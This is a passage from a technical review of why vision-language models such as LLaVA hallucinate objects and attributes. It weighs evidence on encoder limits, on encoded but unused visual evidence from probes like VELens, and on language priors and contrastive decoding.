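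CLIP's similarity score is also limited because it compares a single summary vector for each image, while LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 576 vectors, one for each patch. Li, Koh and Du (2024) measured how much this matters in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. They compared CLIP with multimodal models that use the same encoder, with its weights frozen, on matching images with captions. On a version of MMVP adapted to this format, CLIP got 14.0% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% and LLaMA-3-V got 50.0%. On one set of photographs that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another, CLIP got 1.9% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%.

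Li, Koh and Du also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model received only the summary vector. It answered 8.7% of the left-right pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that received all the patch vectors. The patch vectors therefore contained spatial detail that CLIP's score could not reflect, so the term "CLIP-blind" is more accurate for the score than for the encoder.

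Stronger models also got most questions about such pairs right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, repeated the search on MSCOCO photographs with slightly different thresholds and wrote 800 questions about the results. GPT-4V answered 596 correctly. It got 72 of the 100 orientation questions wrong but none of the 100 shape questions. OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's design, so we can't tell from these results whether it has a better encoder or makes better use of an ordinary one.

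### Probes on the encoder's output

A more direct test is to train a linear probe on the vectors the encoder passes on. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Vision language models are blind*, after building BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks with lines, circles, letters and grids. The four commercial models in their main test averaged 58% on these tasks, which people should find trivial.

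The team probed two small open models, Phi-3.5, which uses CLIP, and LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, which uses SigLIP. One task was to count how often two lines cross (zero, one or two times), and the other was to decide whether two circles overlap. The team generated 6,300 images of lines and 11,100 of circles, and set aside 945 of the line images and 1,110 of the circle images for the final test. They averaged the patch vectors for each image, trained a probe on the averages, and then did the same with the connector's output.

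| Model and task | Guessing | Probe before connector | Probe after connector | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, lines | 33.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| Phi-3.5, circles | 50.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, lines | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, circles | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 83.6% |

On the line task, both full models did little or no better than guessing, although a weighted sum of the encoder's averaged outputs gave the right answer almost every time. This result is more impressive because averaging dilutes local detail. A change to just one of the living-room photograph's 784 visual tokens would shift the average by only 1/784 of that change.

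However, the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the exact task, and the full models had none. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that we should expect a model trained on ordinary images to find it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that a probe trained on circles close to the point of touching also worked on circles farther apart, but a probe trained on the circles farther apart did poorly on the close ones. A language model may likewise have learned to recognise wide gaps but not narrow ones. That would be a utilisation failure, but fixing it would take further training, not just more attention to the image.

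It is also much easier for an encoder to preserve the gap between two circles on a white background than a small lamp in a cluttered room, so other researchers have tried harder visual tasks. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open multimodal models with direct readouts of their encoders on six tasks that depend heavily on vision, including judging depth and finding corresponding points in two images. In a correspondence task, a direct readout compares the encoder's vector at a marked point with its vectors at four candidate points and picks the closest, without using language. The full models chose among the same points by answering a multiple-choice question, and their accuracy fell well below the encoders', in some cases almost to chance.

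*Hidden in plain sight* tested several possible causes. Probes at every layer of the models were about as accurate as the encoder, so the information had not been lost between layers. Adding as many as ten learned vectors to the prompt helped only a little, which suggests that poor wording was not the main problem. Further training raised accuracy more when applied to the language model than to the encoder or the connector. That comparison is uneven because a language model usually has far more weights to adjust than a connector, but the probe results also suggest that the problem lies in the language model.

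*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) also traces the bottleneck to the step from vision to language, this time for judging the slant of a surface from its texture. It probes the visual components of four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Such probing needs careful controls when there are few images, because a probe with many inputs can fit a small dataset by chance. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which probes encoders including those of ten recent open models, addresses this by repeatedly shuffling the labels and checking whether the real score beats 95% of the scores from shuffled labels.

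### Objects that LLaVA gets wrong

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, examined object hallucination more directly than tests of slant, depth and crossing lines do. They collected the questions from POPE's random version that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested whether the model's CLIP encoder could detect the object in question. For each question, they wrote a caption of the form "A photo of a [object]" and measured the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the caption and the image.

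CLIP's answers were 83.01% accurate, with a precision of 83.71% and a recall of 98.33%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect whether an object is present even when LLaVA hallucinates, and that the language model's expectations are mainly to blame. But the three percentages contain more information than the accuracy alone. If "present" is the positive class, as in POPE's own scoring, they imply roughly the following breakdown for every 1,000 wrong answers:

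| LLaVA's error | CLIP: present | CLIP: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "No", but the object was there | 803 | 14 | 817 |
| Answered "Yes", but the object was not there | 156 | 27 | 183 |

Most of LLaVA's errors were therefore missed objects, and CLIP detected nearly all of those. For the objects that LLaVA wrongly reported, CLIP's score also indicated that the object was present about 85% of the time. Always answering "present", without using the images, would have been 82% accurate on the same questions.

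This doesn't show that the encoder caused the invented objects either. Cosine similarity is a continuous score, so the test needed a cut-off, and a low one would label almost everything as present. An AUROC for the two groups of errors would have avoided that problem. The test also used CLIP's summary vector and text encoder, neither of which feeds into LLaVA's language model. *NoLan* provides good evidence that the encoder often registers objects that LLaVA misses, but it doesn't show what the patch vectors contain when LLaVA invents an object.

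One case suggests that a model can represent an invented object before it starts writing its description. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict from LLaVA's activations which types of object its description would mention. LLaVA's description of a photograph of a skateboarder included two benches that weren't there, and the probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the visual tokens. Visual tokens can't attend to the text that follows them, so the description can't have produced this signal.

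Tan and colleagues suggest that the false bench may originate when the model perceives the image. But they show only one conversation, and the probe's labels came from LLaVA's own descriptions rather than from what the photographs showed. A high score for "bench" therefore means that LLaVA tends to mention benches when it has similar activations. If it often adds benches to skate parks, a correctly encoded ramp alone might raise the score. The probe's inputs also included activations from every layer of the language model, so the signal may not have come from the encoder. A better test would be to train a probe on the encoder's output alone, with labels for what the photographs show, and apply it to hundreds of objects that LLaVA has invented.

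### Changing the encoder or the resolution

If encoders cause most hallucinations, replacing a weak one should remove many of them. Tong's team tested this by interleaving DINOv2's patch vectors with CLIP's and training LLaVA on the combination. They scored the model on MMVP and POPE, and tried larger images with CLIP alone.

| Model | Encoder | Image size (pixels) | MMVP | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
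| LLaVA | CLIP | 224 × 224 | 5.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA | CLIP | 336 × 336 | 6.0 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA | CLIP and DINOv2 | 224 × 224 | 16.7 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 336 × 336 | 24.7 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP and DINOv2 | 224 × 224 | 28.0 | 86.3 |

Adding DINOv2 tripled the original LLaVA's MMVP score but raised its POPE score by only one point. With DINOv2, LLaVA-1.5 answered five more of the 150 MMVP pairs correctly and scored 0.4 points higher on POPE. The LLaVA-1.5 comparison may understate the benefit because the two-encoder version used smaller images.

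The largest difference in the table is between LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 when both use the same CLIP encoder and image size. The newer model scored 18.7 points higher on MMVP and 35.8 points higher on POPE. It has a newer language model and was trained on a larger, more varied set of instruction examples, among other changes. For these two models, improvements outside the encoder reduced object hallucination far more than adding a second encoder did.

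The team also blended the two encoders' vectors in different proportions. The original LLaVA's MMVP score peaked at 18.7 with 75% DINOv2 and fell to 13.4 with DINOv2 alone. Its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 with CLIP alone to 68.5 with DINOv2 alone. DINOv2's vectors are probably harder for a language model to interpret, even where they preserve more detail, because DINOv2, unlike CLIP, did not learn to relate images to words.

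Higher resolution made almost no difference in the table, although it more than doubled the number of patches. But MMVP is a poor test of resolution, because more pixels should matter most when an object is tiny, like the 30-pixel lamp at the far end of the living room, and Tong's team did not select the images for small objects. BlindTest varies image size systematically, and the main models performed about equally well at different sizes on several of its tasks.

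More visual tokens can even make recognition worse. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on optical illusions that hide content in a larger scene, and found that shrinking the image helped. In its examples, models recognised the hidden content when the image produced a run of 6 or 10 repetitive tokens, but not when the run was 666 tokens long. People also see this kind of illusion more easily from a distance, so the result is weak evidence about small objects.

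Researchers have also tried retraining the encoder. Huang's team trained LLaVA-1.5 on 960 questions designed to cause hallucinations, updating the encoder along with the rest of the model. On 240 new questions, the number of correct answers rose from about 55 to 71. On the 30 questions about whether objects exist, it rose from seven to eight, and the model's POPE score fell from 85.9 to 84.8. Because every part of the model changed at once, the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder caused the gains. *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* (2025) retrains the encoder separately, before it is attached to a language model, so that its vectors better reflect what is in each region of the image. This design is more promising for testing the encoder's role, though it was aimed at spatial understanding, not hallucination.

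The strongest result in favour of better visual input comes from Tan's team, who ran a separate object detector on each image and put its findings into LLaVA's prompt. Without further training, the model reached an F1 of 95.4 on POPE's random version and 85.8 on the adversarial one, ahead of every method they compared it with. The detector may have supplied evidence that CLIP lost, but it also presented that evidence as a list of objects, which a language model can use far more easily than hundreds of patch vectors.

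### What the language model can repair

A weak encoder causes fewer problems if the language model can make up for it. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,840 labelled parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 images. A patch of fur is hard to identify as an ear without the surrounding head, so the model has to combine information from different patches.

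The team used the logit lens to check whether the activations for a part's patches could be decoded into the right word. This technique applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to rank the whole vocabulary. For an ear, for example, the score was better the higher "ear" ranked at the ear's patches. They then blocked attention between those patches and the rest of the image in the encoder, the language model or both.

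Blocking attention in the language model alone made little difference, so the encoder had normally done most of the needed visual processing already. Blocking it in both places sharply lowered scores. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the language model recovered much of what was lost, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 recovered more than the smaller models did.

This recovery had limits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, blocking the last six of the encoder's 24 layers had almost no effect, but blocking the last 18 did about as much damage as blocking all of them. Takishita and colleagues infer that the first six layers extract basic visual features that the language model cannot reconstruct. But leaving only those six intact hardly helped, which suggests that the middle layers matter at least as much.

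The experiment also gave the language model all of the image patches. It only stopped the patches from exchanging information inside the encoder, so the language model could still combine them itself. If the encoder had discarded the difference between a hat and a lampshade, the language model could not have recovered it from the patches. The animals and people were also large, each filling at least a fifth of the picture.

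BlindTest shows more simply that the language model matters. The 0.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision have identical encoders, yet the larger one was much better at naming a circled letter in a word. Using context to interpret a poor patch could also cause mistakes. The sofa and bookshelf that help the model recognise a blurred lamp could lead it to mistake a blurred coat stand for a lamp.

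### Why lost detail does not explain missing doubt

Even an encoder that loses a great deal of detail should not make a model overconfident. Suppose that 100 photographs all produce the same vectors, and that 60 of them show a lamp and 40 show a coat stand with a hat. The model can't tell which is which, but it could still learn how often each occurs. If it gives "Yes" a probability of $q$ when asked about a lamp, and "No" the rest, its average training loss is

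$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is about 0.67, and rises to about 1.85 at $q = 0.99$. Training on a representative set of such photographs would therefore push the model towards 60%, and the more detail the encoder lost, the less certain the model would become. If a model is 99% sure in this situation, the cause is what it learned to do with the vectors. One likely reason is the shortage of "No" answers and refusals among instruction examples, which Bai and colleagues describe in their survey.

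A well-calibrated model could still mislead its user. If it assigns 60% to "Yes" and 40% to "No" and always picks the likelier token, it answers "Yes" and the user sees no sign of its doubt. It would express that doubt only if it had learned that "I can't tell" is a better reply to an uncertain question than its best guess.

In BlindTest, when an image contained more than five overlapping circles and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted them, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, whether there were six circles or nine. Blurred vision alone should have produced a wider spread of answers. Rahmanzadehgervi's team attribute the fixed answer to the five rings of the Olympic logo. In some of Tong's examples, GPT-4V followed a wrong answer with an explanation that cited details not in the image. A weak encoder could account for the wrong answer, but not for the details invented to support it.

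## Counting errors in which the evidence was encoded but not used

Encoders often preserve details that the full model then gets wrong, but probes on a few chosen tasks don't show how common such errors are. Veikherman and colleagues took models' wrong answers about ordinary photographs and estimated the share that were utilisation failures, in which the model had encoded the evidence for the right answer. The rest are representation failures.

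The team tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 photographs from a public dataset in which people had marked objects and labelled their attributes. The photographs contain more than 17 objects each on average. Each question asked for the colour, material or shape of one object, such as a traffic light, and listed the allowed answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes). LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong.

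### What the method estimates

For each wrong answer, let $\phi$ be 1 if the model's activations contain enough visual evidence for the right answer, and 0 if they don't. The quantity to estimate is

$$\mu = P(\phi = 1 \mid \text{the answer is wrong})$$

Nobody can observe $\phi$ directly, so the team uses a probe as a stand-in. The team estimates $\mu$ as the share of wrong answers for which the probe detects evidence for the right answer. For a question about the colour of a red traffic light, the probe has to detect two pieces of evidence, one for the light's location and one for its being red.

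### How VELens looks for an attribute

The team's own probe is VELens (Visual Evidence Lens). Suppose the question is about the colour of a lamp with a green shade.

1. VELens takes the visual tokens that fall inside the lamp's marked region, at every layer of the language model.
2. It uses the logit lens on each of them to rank the whole vocabulary.
3. It finds the best rank of any form of "green" (with or without a capital letter or a leading space) and compares it with the ranks of the other ten colours. The score is the share of competing tokens that rank lower. If there are 40 of these and 36 rank below "green", the score is 0.9.
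4. It averages the scores over the lamp's visual tokens, which leaves one number per layer.
5. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, combines the layers' scores. The team trains it on objects that people labelled as green or not green. A probability of at least 0.5 counts as evidence.

Combining layers helps because evidence for different attributes appears at different depths. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for material is strong in the early layers, while evidence for colour rises sharply near the end.

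This design partly addresses the objection that the BlindTest probes, trained on thousands of examples of the exact task, could have learned to do it themselves. VELens has less room to do so because it learns only about 30 weights, one per layer, and reads the evidence through the model's own vocabulary. The visual tokens also come before the question, so its wording cannot affect their scores.

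For attributes, VELens reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.97, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 for ordinary linear probes. Shape was the hardest attribute, probably because a patch from the middle of a table can show its colour but not its outline. VELens can also detect the object itself, by ranking "lamp" against the rest of the vocabulary, but it did worse than a probe that measures how strongly the word "lamp" in the question attends to the visual tokens inside the marked region. Combining this probe for the object with VELens for the attribute gave an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

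### Bounding the true share

Even a good probe makes mistakes in both directions, so the team derived limits on the estimate's error. They edited each photograph in two ways that leave the right answer unchanged. One edit added noise to the object to weaken the evidence, and the other blurred everything else to make the object stand out.

Among the wrong answers, let $n$ be the share for which the probe finds no evidence in the original photograph, and $n_-$ the share for which it finds none in the noisy version. Let $d$ and $d_+$ be the shares for which it does find evidence, in the original and in the version with blurred surroundings. The theorem is

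$$1 - \frac{n}{n_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{d}{d_+}$$

The lower bound assumes that the probe detects no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does on the noisy photographs. This is plausible because moderate noise leaves some evidence behind. The upper bound assumes that the probe detects evidence that is truly present at least as often as it does in the photographs with blurred surroundings.

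Representation failures make up a fraction $1-\mu$ of the errors, and by assumption the probe finds nothing on at least a fraction $n_-$ of them. These cases are among the probe's empty results, so $n \ge n_-(1-\mu)$, and rearranging gives the lower bound.

Out of every 1,000 wrong answers from LLaVA, the probe detects the evidence in 844 and finds none in 156. The published lower bound implies that, with noise on the object, the probe finds no evidence in about 69% of cases (a back-calculated figure). If the evidence was truly missing in $U$ of the 1,000 errors, the probe should find none in at least 69.3% of those $U$ errors. Since it found none in only 156 errors, $U$ can be at most 156/0.693, or 225. At least 775 of the errors are therefore utilisation failures.

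| Model | Evidence detected (estimate of $\mu$) | No evidence detected | None detected with noise (back-calculated) | Lower bound on $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 15.6% | about 69% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 30.0% | about 77% | 61.0% |

The back-calculated figures are approximate, partly because LLaVA's detection rate in the noise experiment starts at 86.5% instead of 84.4%. The upper bound is not very informative. For LLaVA it is about 97%, because blurring the surroundings raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

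### Ways the estimate could be too high

The lower bound depends on its assumption. It would fall below 50% if the probe detected no evidence in fewer than 31% of the LLaVA errors in which evidence was truly missing, or in fewer than 60% of such errors for Qwen. Qwen's result therefore has much less room for error.

The assumption could fail if the probe detects associations instead of evidence. If the encoder loses a banana's colour but keeps its shape, the banana's visual tokens might still rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow. The probe would then detect evidence that didn't come from the pixels. Noise hides the shape as well as the colour, so it prevents this kind of false detection. The probe would therefore find no evidence more often on noisy photographs than on real representation failures, and the bound would be too high.

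In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on images of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, where the association with yellow points to the wrong answer. Linear probes could read the colour from early layers in every model, with an AUROC above 0.86. A model's activations for the blue banana and a yellow one differed about as much when it answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The strength of this encoding barely predicted which answers would be right (AUROC 0.53). The finding that models encode colours they fail to report therefore does not depend on VELens, although this study does not check VELens's percentages.

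Labels are another source of error. To keep the list of answers short, Veikherman's team merged fine-grained labels into broader ones, so "silver" became "gray" and "octagonal" became "triangular". The correct shape for an octagonal stop sign is therefore "triangular", and a model that answers "round" is marked wrong. VELens was trained on the merged labels, so it could detect "evidence" for "triangular" and count a reasonable answer as a utilisation failure. Cases this odd are probably rare, but ambiguous ones, such as whether a jacket is brown or orange, may be more common.

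### Directing attention to the object

If the model has encoded the evidence but doesn't use it, making it attend to the right place should help. Veikherman's team tested this by adding 2, at every layer, to the pre-softmax attention scores between the question's tokens and the visual tokens inside the object's region. This multiplies the weight of those visual tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to other tokens.

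The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports the idea that the two groups of errors have different causes. About three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so simply attending more to the object can't fix most of them. The intervention also made 4.7% of the right answers wrong, and a stronger version did so for 10%. If these rates hold for LLaVA alone, the intervention would correct about 91 of the 392 wrong answers it gives per 1,000 questions and make about 29 right answers wrong.

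The intervention also requires knowing where the object is, which the experiment took from the dataset's labels. A user who asks about a traffic light hasn't drawn a box around it, so the model has to find it. The intervention therefore does a part of the task that the model may have failed at, and the team presents it as a proof of concept.

A successful probe and a successful intervention together do not prove that a model encoded visual evidence and failed to use it. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. A linear probe recovered the right answer from the model's activations 94% of the time, while the model was right only 59% of the time. Amplifying the relevant direction in the activations raised its accuracy to 79%. But when the team replaced the photographs with plain grey images, the model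 still scored 60% and the same amplification still added 19 points. The model mostly answered "above" regardless of the image, and the gain from amplification did not come from unused visual evidence.

VELens is less exposed to this problem because it reads the attribute from visual tokens that the question can't influence. But the attention-based object probe does use the question. A version of the grey-image test, such as removing the object's colour, would show how much of the detected evidence comes from the pixels.

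### Why the count does not cover invented objects

Veikherman's team tested two models of similar size on three attributes and asked only about objects that were in the photograph. Their percentages therefore cover errors such as calling a green lampshade white, but not cases where a model invents an object.

The method would be hard to extend to those cases. The team suggests that VELens could search the whole image for evidence of an object. But when the right answer is "No", the probe could at best find nothing, and that result would not distinguish an absent object from one the encoder had failed to capture.

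Genpei Zhang's *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) applied the logit lens to errors by LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on POPE's adversarial version, which does include absent objects. In 68% to 91% of the models' errors, the right answer ranked first at some point in the middle layers. This happened in at least 95% of cases where a model wrongly answered "No", but in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "Yes".

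These results suggest that when a model misses an object, it may still hold evidence for the object that it does not use. They give almost no sign that a model holds an unused "No" when it reports an object that is not there. Even the result for missed objects may not show unused evidence, because middle layers that favoured "Yes" for every photograph would produce the same pattern without containing any evidence about the object.

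Zhang also copied activations from questions that the models had answered correctly into questions that they had got wrong, and this almost never corrected the answer. He concludes that the middle-layer signal does not drive the output. However, the two questions in each pair had opposite right answers, and the only options were "Yes" and "No". The right answer to the first question was therefore the same as the model's wrong answer to the second. The copied activations would tend to reinforce that mistake, so the test provides little evidence about whether the signal matters.

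### Where unused evidence goes missing

"Encoded but not used" covers any failure between the visual tokens and the answer. Liu and colleagues studied visual representations inside the language model by directly comparing the value vectors that visual tokens supply to attention, without training a probe. They did this on three tasks that the full models also answered as multiple-choice questions. In the art-style task, the model must pick which of two pictures matches the style of a third. In the correspondence task, it must find the same point on two objects, such as the left ear of two cats.

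| Task | Options | Model wrong | Value vectors right, model wrong | As a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 2 | 46.2% | 33.3% | 72% |
| Visual similarity | 2 | 20.7% | 18.5% | 89% |
| Correspondence | 4 | 64.0% | 7.5% | 12% |

The last column, calculated from the published results, is comparable to Veikherman's estimates. The first two tasks give similar figures, although with only two options, random guessing would also be right on about half of the errors. On correspondence, guessing would be right about 25% of the time, and the value vectors did worse than that because they tended to fail on the same items as the model. The share of utilisation failures therefore varies widely between tasks, and the figures for colour, material and shape may not hold for other questions.

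Liu's team also found that some visual information is lost as it passes through the model's layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the visual tokens became better at separating objects from their background through the early layers, then much worse in the later ones. VELens counts evidence from any layer, so an error could qualify as a utilisation failure even if the evidence had faded by the time the model needed it. Multimodal training also weakened the SigLIP encoder. The original did better than LLaVA-OneVision's retrained version on all six of the team's tests, and on three of them the language model did not make up the difference.

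Some visual tokens have key vectors that hardly change from one photograph to the next, so these vectors probably carry little information about a photograph's content. When the same team stopped text tokens from attending to those visual tokens in the last ten layers, LLaVA-OneVision's score on the hallucination benchmark POPE rose from 78.1 to 81.2. The encoder was the same in both conditions, so the errors this removed must have arisen after the encoding stage.

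*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) located the loss more precisely, using tasks that require matching a marked point in one image to one of four candidates in another. When the images contained exact copies of the same squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe on the last token before its reply did so 64% of the time. The result of the comparison had reached that token, but the output did not reflect it. Removing or amplifying the signal the probe found changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which suggests that the output doesn't depend on that signal.

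When matching parts of different objects in real photographs, the model failed at an earlier stage. The model and the probe at the answer position were both right about 43% of the time, while a readout from the visual tokens was 16 points more accurate. The visual tokens held the information, but the model compared them poorly and the result never reached the answer position. Training only the 32 attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) that let the second image's tokens attend to the first image's raised accuracy from 43% to 71%. This training changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

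VELens cannot separate these two faults because it reads only the visual tokens. Other studies suggest that the evidence often gets well beyond those tokens. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deeper layers attend more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, whether or not the answer is right. It also describes a type of failure in which the model declines to answer although the evidence is there. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that when an image conflicts with a model's expectations, the evidence reaches the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

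### What remains for self-knowledge to explain

These findings narrow the claim that models hallucinate because they do not recognise what they cannot see. If Veikherman's bounds hold, the encoder failed to capture the evidence in at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39% of Qwen's. In the rest, it captured what the question required, so the model had no encoder limit to recognise. The bounds apply only to questions that the photograph can answer, so they do not show how models behave when the photograph lacks the evidence.

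Poor self-knowledge could still contribute to the remaining errors in a different way, because the model might have been able to detect that its answer was weakly supported. Suppose it calls the green lampshade white. If the evidence for green never reached the answer position, "white" was little more than a guess among 11 colours, and a well-calibrated model would have given it a low probability. If the evidence did reach that position but was slightly outweighed, the logit for "green" would have been almost as high as the logit for "white".

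Nooralahzadeh's team found narrow margins of this kind in InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, two of the three models that most often failed to report the recoloured object's colour. On average, the answer that matched the image had a logit only 0.6 to 1.0 higher than the expected answer's, which gives it a probability of about 65% to 73% in a choice between the two. Across seven models, those with a wider average lead answered correctly more often. That correlation is partly built in, because a model gives the answer with the higher logit, and an average lead doesn't show how close the individual errors were. Still, these results make it plausible that some wrong answers come with a detectable sign of doubt.

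To use that sign, a model would need to estimate how well the image supported its answer, rather than how clear the image was. Training it to detect dark corners and cropped objects would not help with the green lampshade, which was in plain view.

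## Whether expectations learned from text override the image

When the evidence in an image is weak, a language prior (an expectation learned from text) may determine the model's answer. Bedrooms usually have lamps, so if a model is asked whether a dim photograph of a bedroom shows a lamp, its prior favours "Yes" even without the image. Ren and colleagues favour the language-prior account, which holds that models hallucinate because such expectations outweigh what the image shows.

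### Adding the prior to the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how a prior and an image should combine. For a yes-or-no question $q$ about an image $I$, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, write it in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds):

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid I,q)}{P(\text{no}\mid I,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(I\mid \text{yes},q)}{P(I\mid \text{no},q)}}_{\text{visual evidence}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid q)}{P(\text{no}\mid q)}}_{\text{prior}}$$

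In a model, the left side is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit.

Suppose 90% of bedrooms have a lamp. The odds are 9 to 1, so the prior is about 2.2 in log-odds. The photograph is dim, but the bedside table looks bare, and a bedroom without a lamp is 3.3 times as likely to produce a photograph like this as a bedroom with one. The visual evidence is then about −1.2. Adding the two gives 1.0, so the probability of "Yes" is about 73%. If the photograph were sharp and the table plainly bare, the evidence might be −6, and the probability of "Yes" would drop to about 2%.

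"Yes" is a reasonable guess for the dim photograph, but the model should express doubt when giving it. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, so it should abstain here.

The prior account and the self-knowledge account therefore explain different parts of the same error. The prior explains why the model reports a lamp rather than a telescope, while poor self-knowledge explains why it does so without expressing doubt. The source of the model's confidence also can't be recovered from the sum alone. A total of 1.0 could come from a prior of 2.2 and evidence of −1.2, or from a neutral prior and evidence of 1.0. The answer is "Yes" at 73% either way, but the image supports it only in the second case. To recognise a perceptual limit, a model would have to track the visual term separately from the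 total.

Giving a prior too much weight can also be a fault in itself. A model that gave visual evidence a third of its proper weight would assign "Yes" a probability of 55% even for the sharp photograph of the bare table. *Believing Is Seeing* cites a finding by Barua, Mahowald and Rudman that models weigh conflicting text and images like biased Bayesian observers, with weights that differ between models.

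### Images that contradict the prior

*Believing Is Seeing* tests whether the two terms really add. It uses 2,320 images that conflict with expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. The team measured each prior by asking for the answer without the image, varied the clarity of the image with blur and noise, and fitted

$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{image wins}) = a \log \tau - b\pi + c$$

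where $\tau$ is the clarity of the image and $\pi$ is the strength of the prior. On the main set of images, undegraded pictures won 64% to 82% of the conflicts, depending on the model, so the prior won the rest.

Both weights were reliably positive on ten of the eleven models. On the other, Gemma-3, the weight for the prior could have been zero. The effects also added up much as the formula predicts. On models that take images of a fixed size, the strongest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak or strong. Adding text that strengthened or weakened the prior moved the answers of three LLaVA models in the predicted direction, so the prior's effect is causal.

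Clarity and prior strength influence models on average, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between conflicts, so they poorly predict which images a model will get wrong.

Expectations learned from text are also hard to isolate in yes-or-no questions. When the LLaVA models answered questions about ordinary photographs from the NaturalBench benchmark without seeing the image, they mostly defaulted to "Yes" or "No" rather than using knowledge about particular objects. The models still lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy when the photograph contradicted that default. Removing the image therefore measures expectations about particular objects together with a general bias toward one answer.

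### Trying to subtract the prior

If priors cause hallucination, removing them should help. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced an influential way to attempt this without retraining. The model runs twice, once on the original image and once on a copy with heavy noise, where it has little to rely on except its prior. The method then combines the logits $z$ from the two runs:

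$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{clean}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{noisy}}$$

If the noise destroys all the visual evidence, the clean run gives the evidence plus the prior, and the noisy run gives only the prior. Combining them gives the prior plus $(1+\alpha)$ times the evidence, so the method amplifies the evidence and leaves the prior unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, the score for the dim bedroom falls from 1.0 to −0.2, and the model answers "No". That would be an improvement if the model had underweighted the image, but in this example it had weighted the evidence and the prior correctly, so the new answer is wrong 73% of the time.

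In practice, running the model on a noisy image does not isolate the expectations it learned from text. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and examined 257 false "Yes" answers. Contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of them further towards "Yes". The average shift towards "Yes" was 3.3 log-odds for false "Yes" answers and 3.6 for correct ones. The size of the shift distinguished false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance.

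Adding the same constant to every question's yes-no margin raised POPE accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, which beat all three contrastive methods tested. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already found that telling models to choose "Yes" whenever possible worked about as well as contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding did little for captions either. When LLaVA sampled words according to their probabilities, 57.4% of captions contained an object absent from the image, and contrastive decoding lowered this only to 57.2%. Always choosing the most likely word lowered it to 50.0%.

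These results discredit the method more than the idea that the language prior causes hallucination, because a subtraction that misses the prior can't test that idea. LLaVA was less likely to say "Yes" to the noisy copies, so something in the clean photographs must have contributed to the false "Yes" answers. Part of the difference may be that noise makes "Yes" less likely in general, but a scene can also trigger expectations of its own.

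### Expectations that the scene triggers

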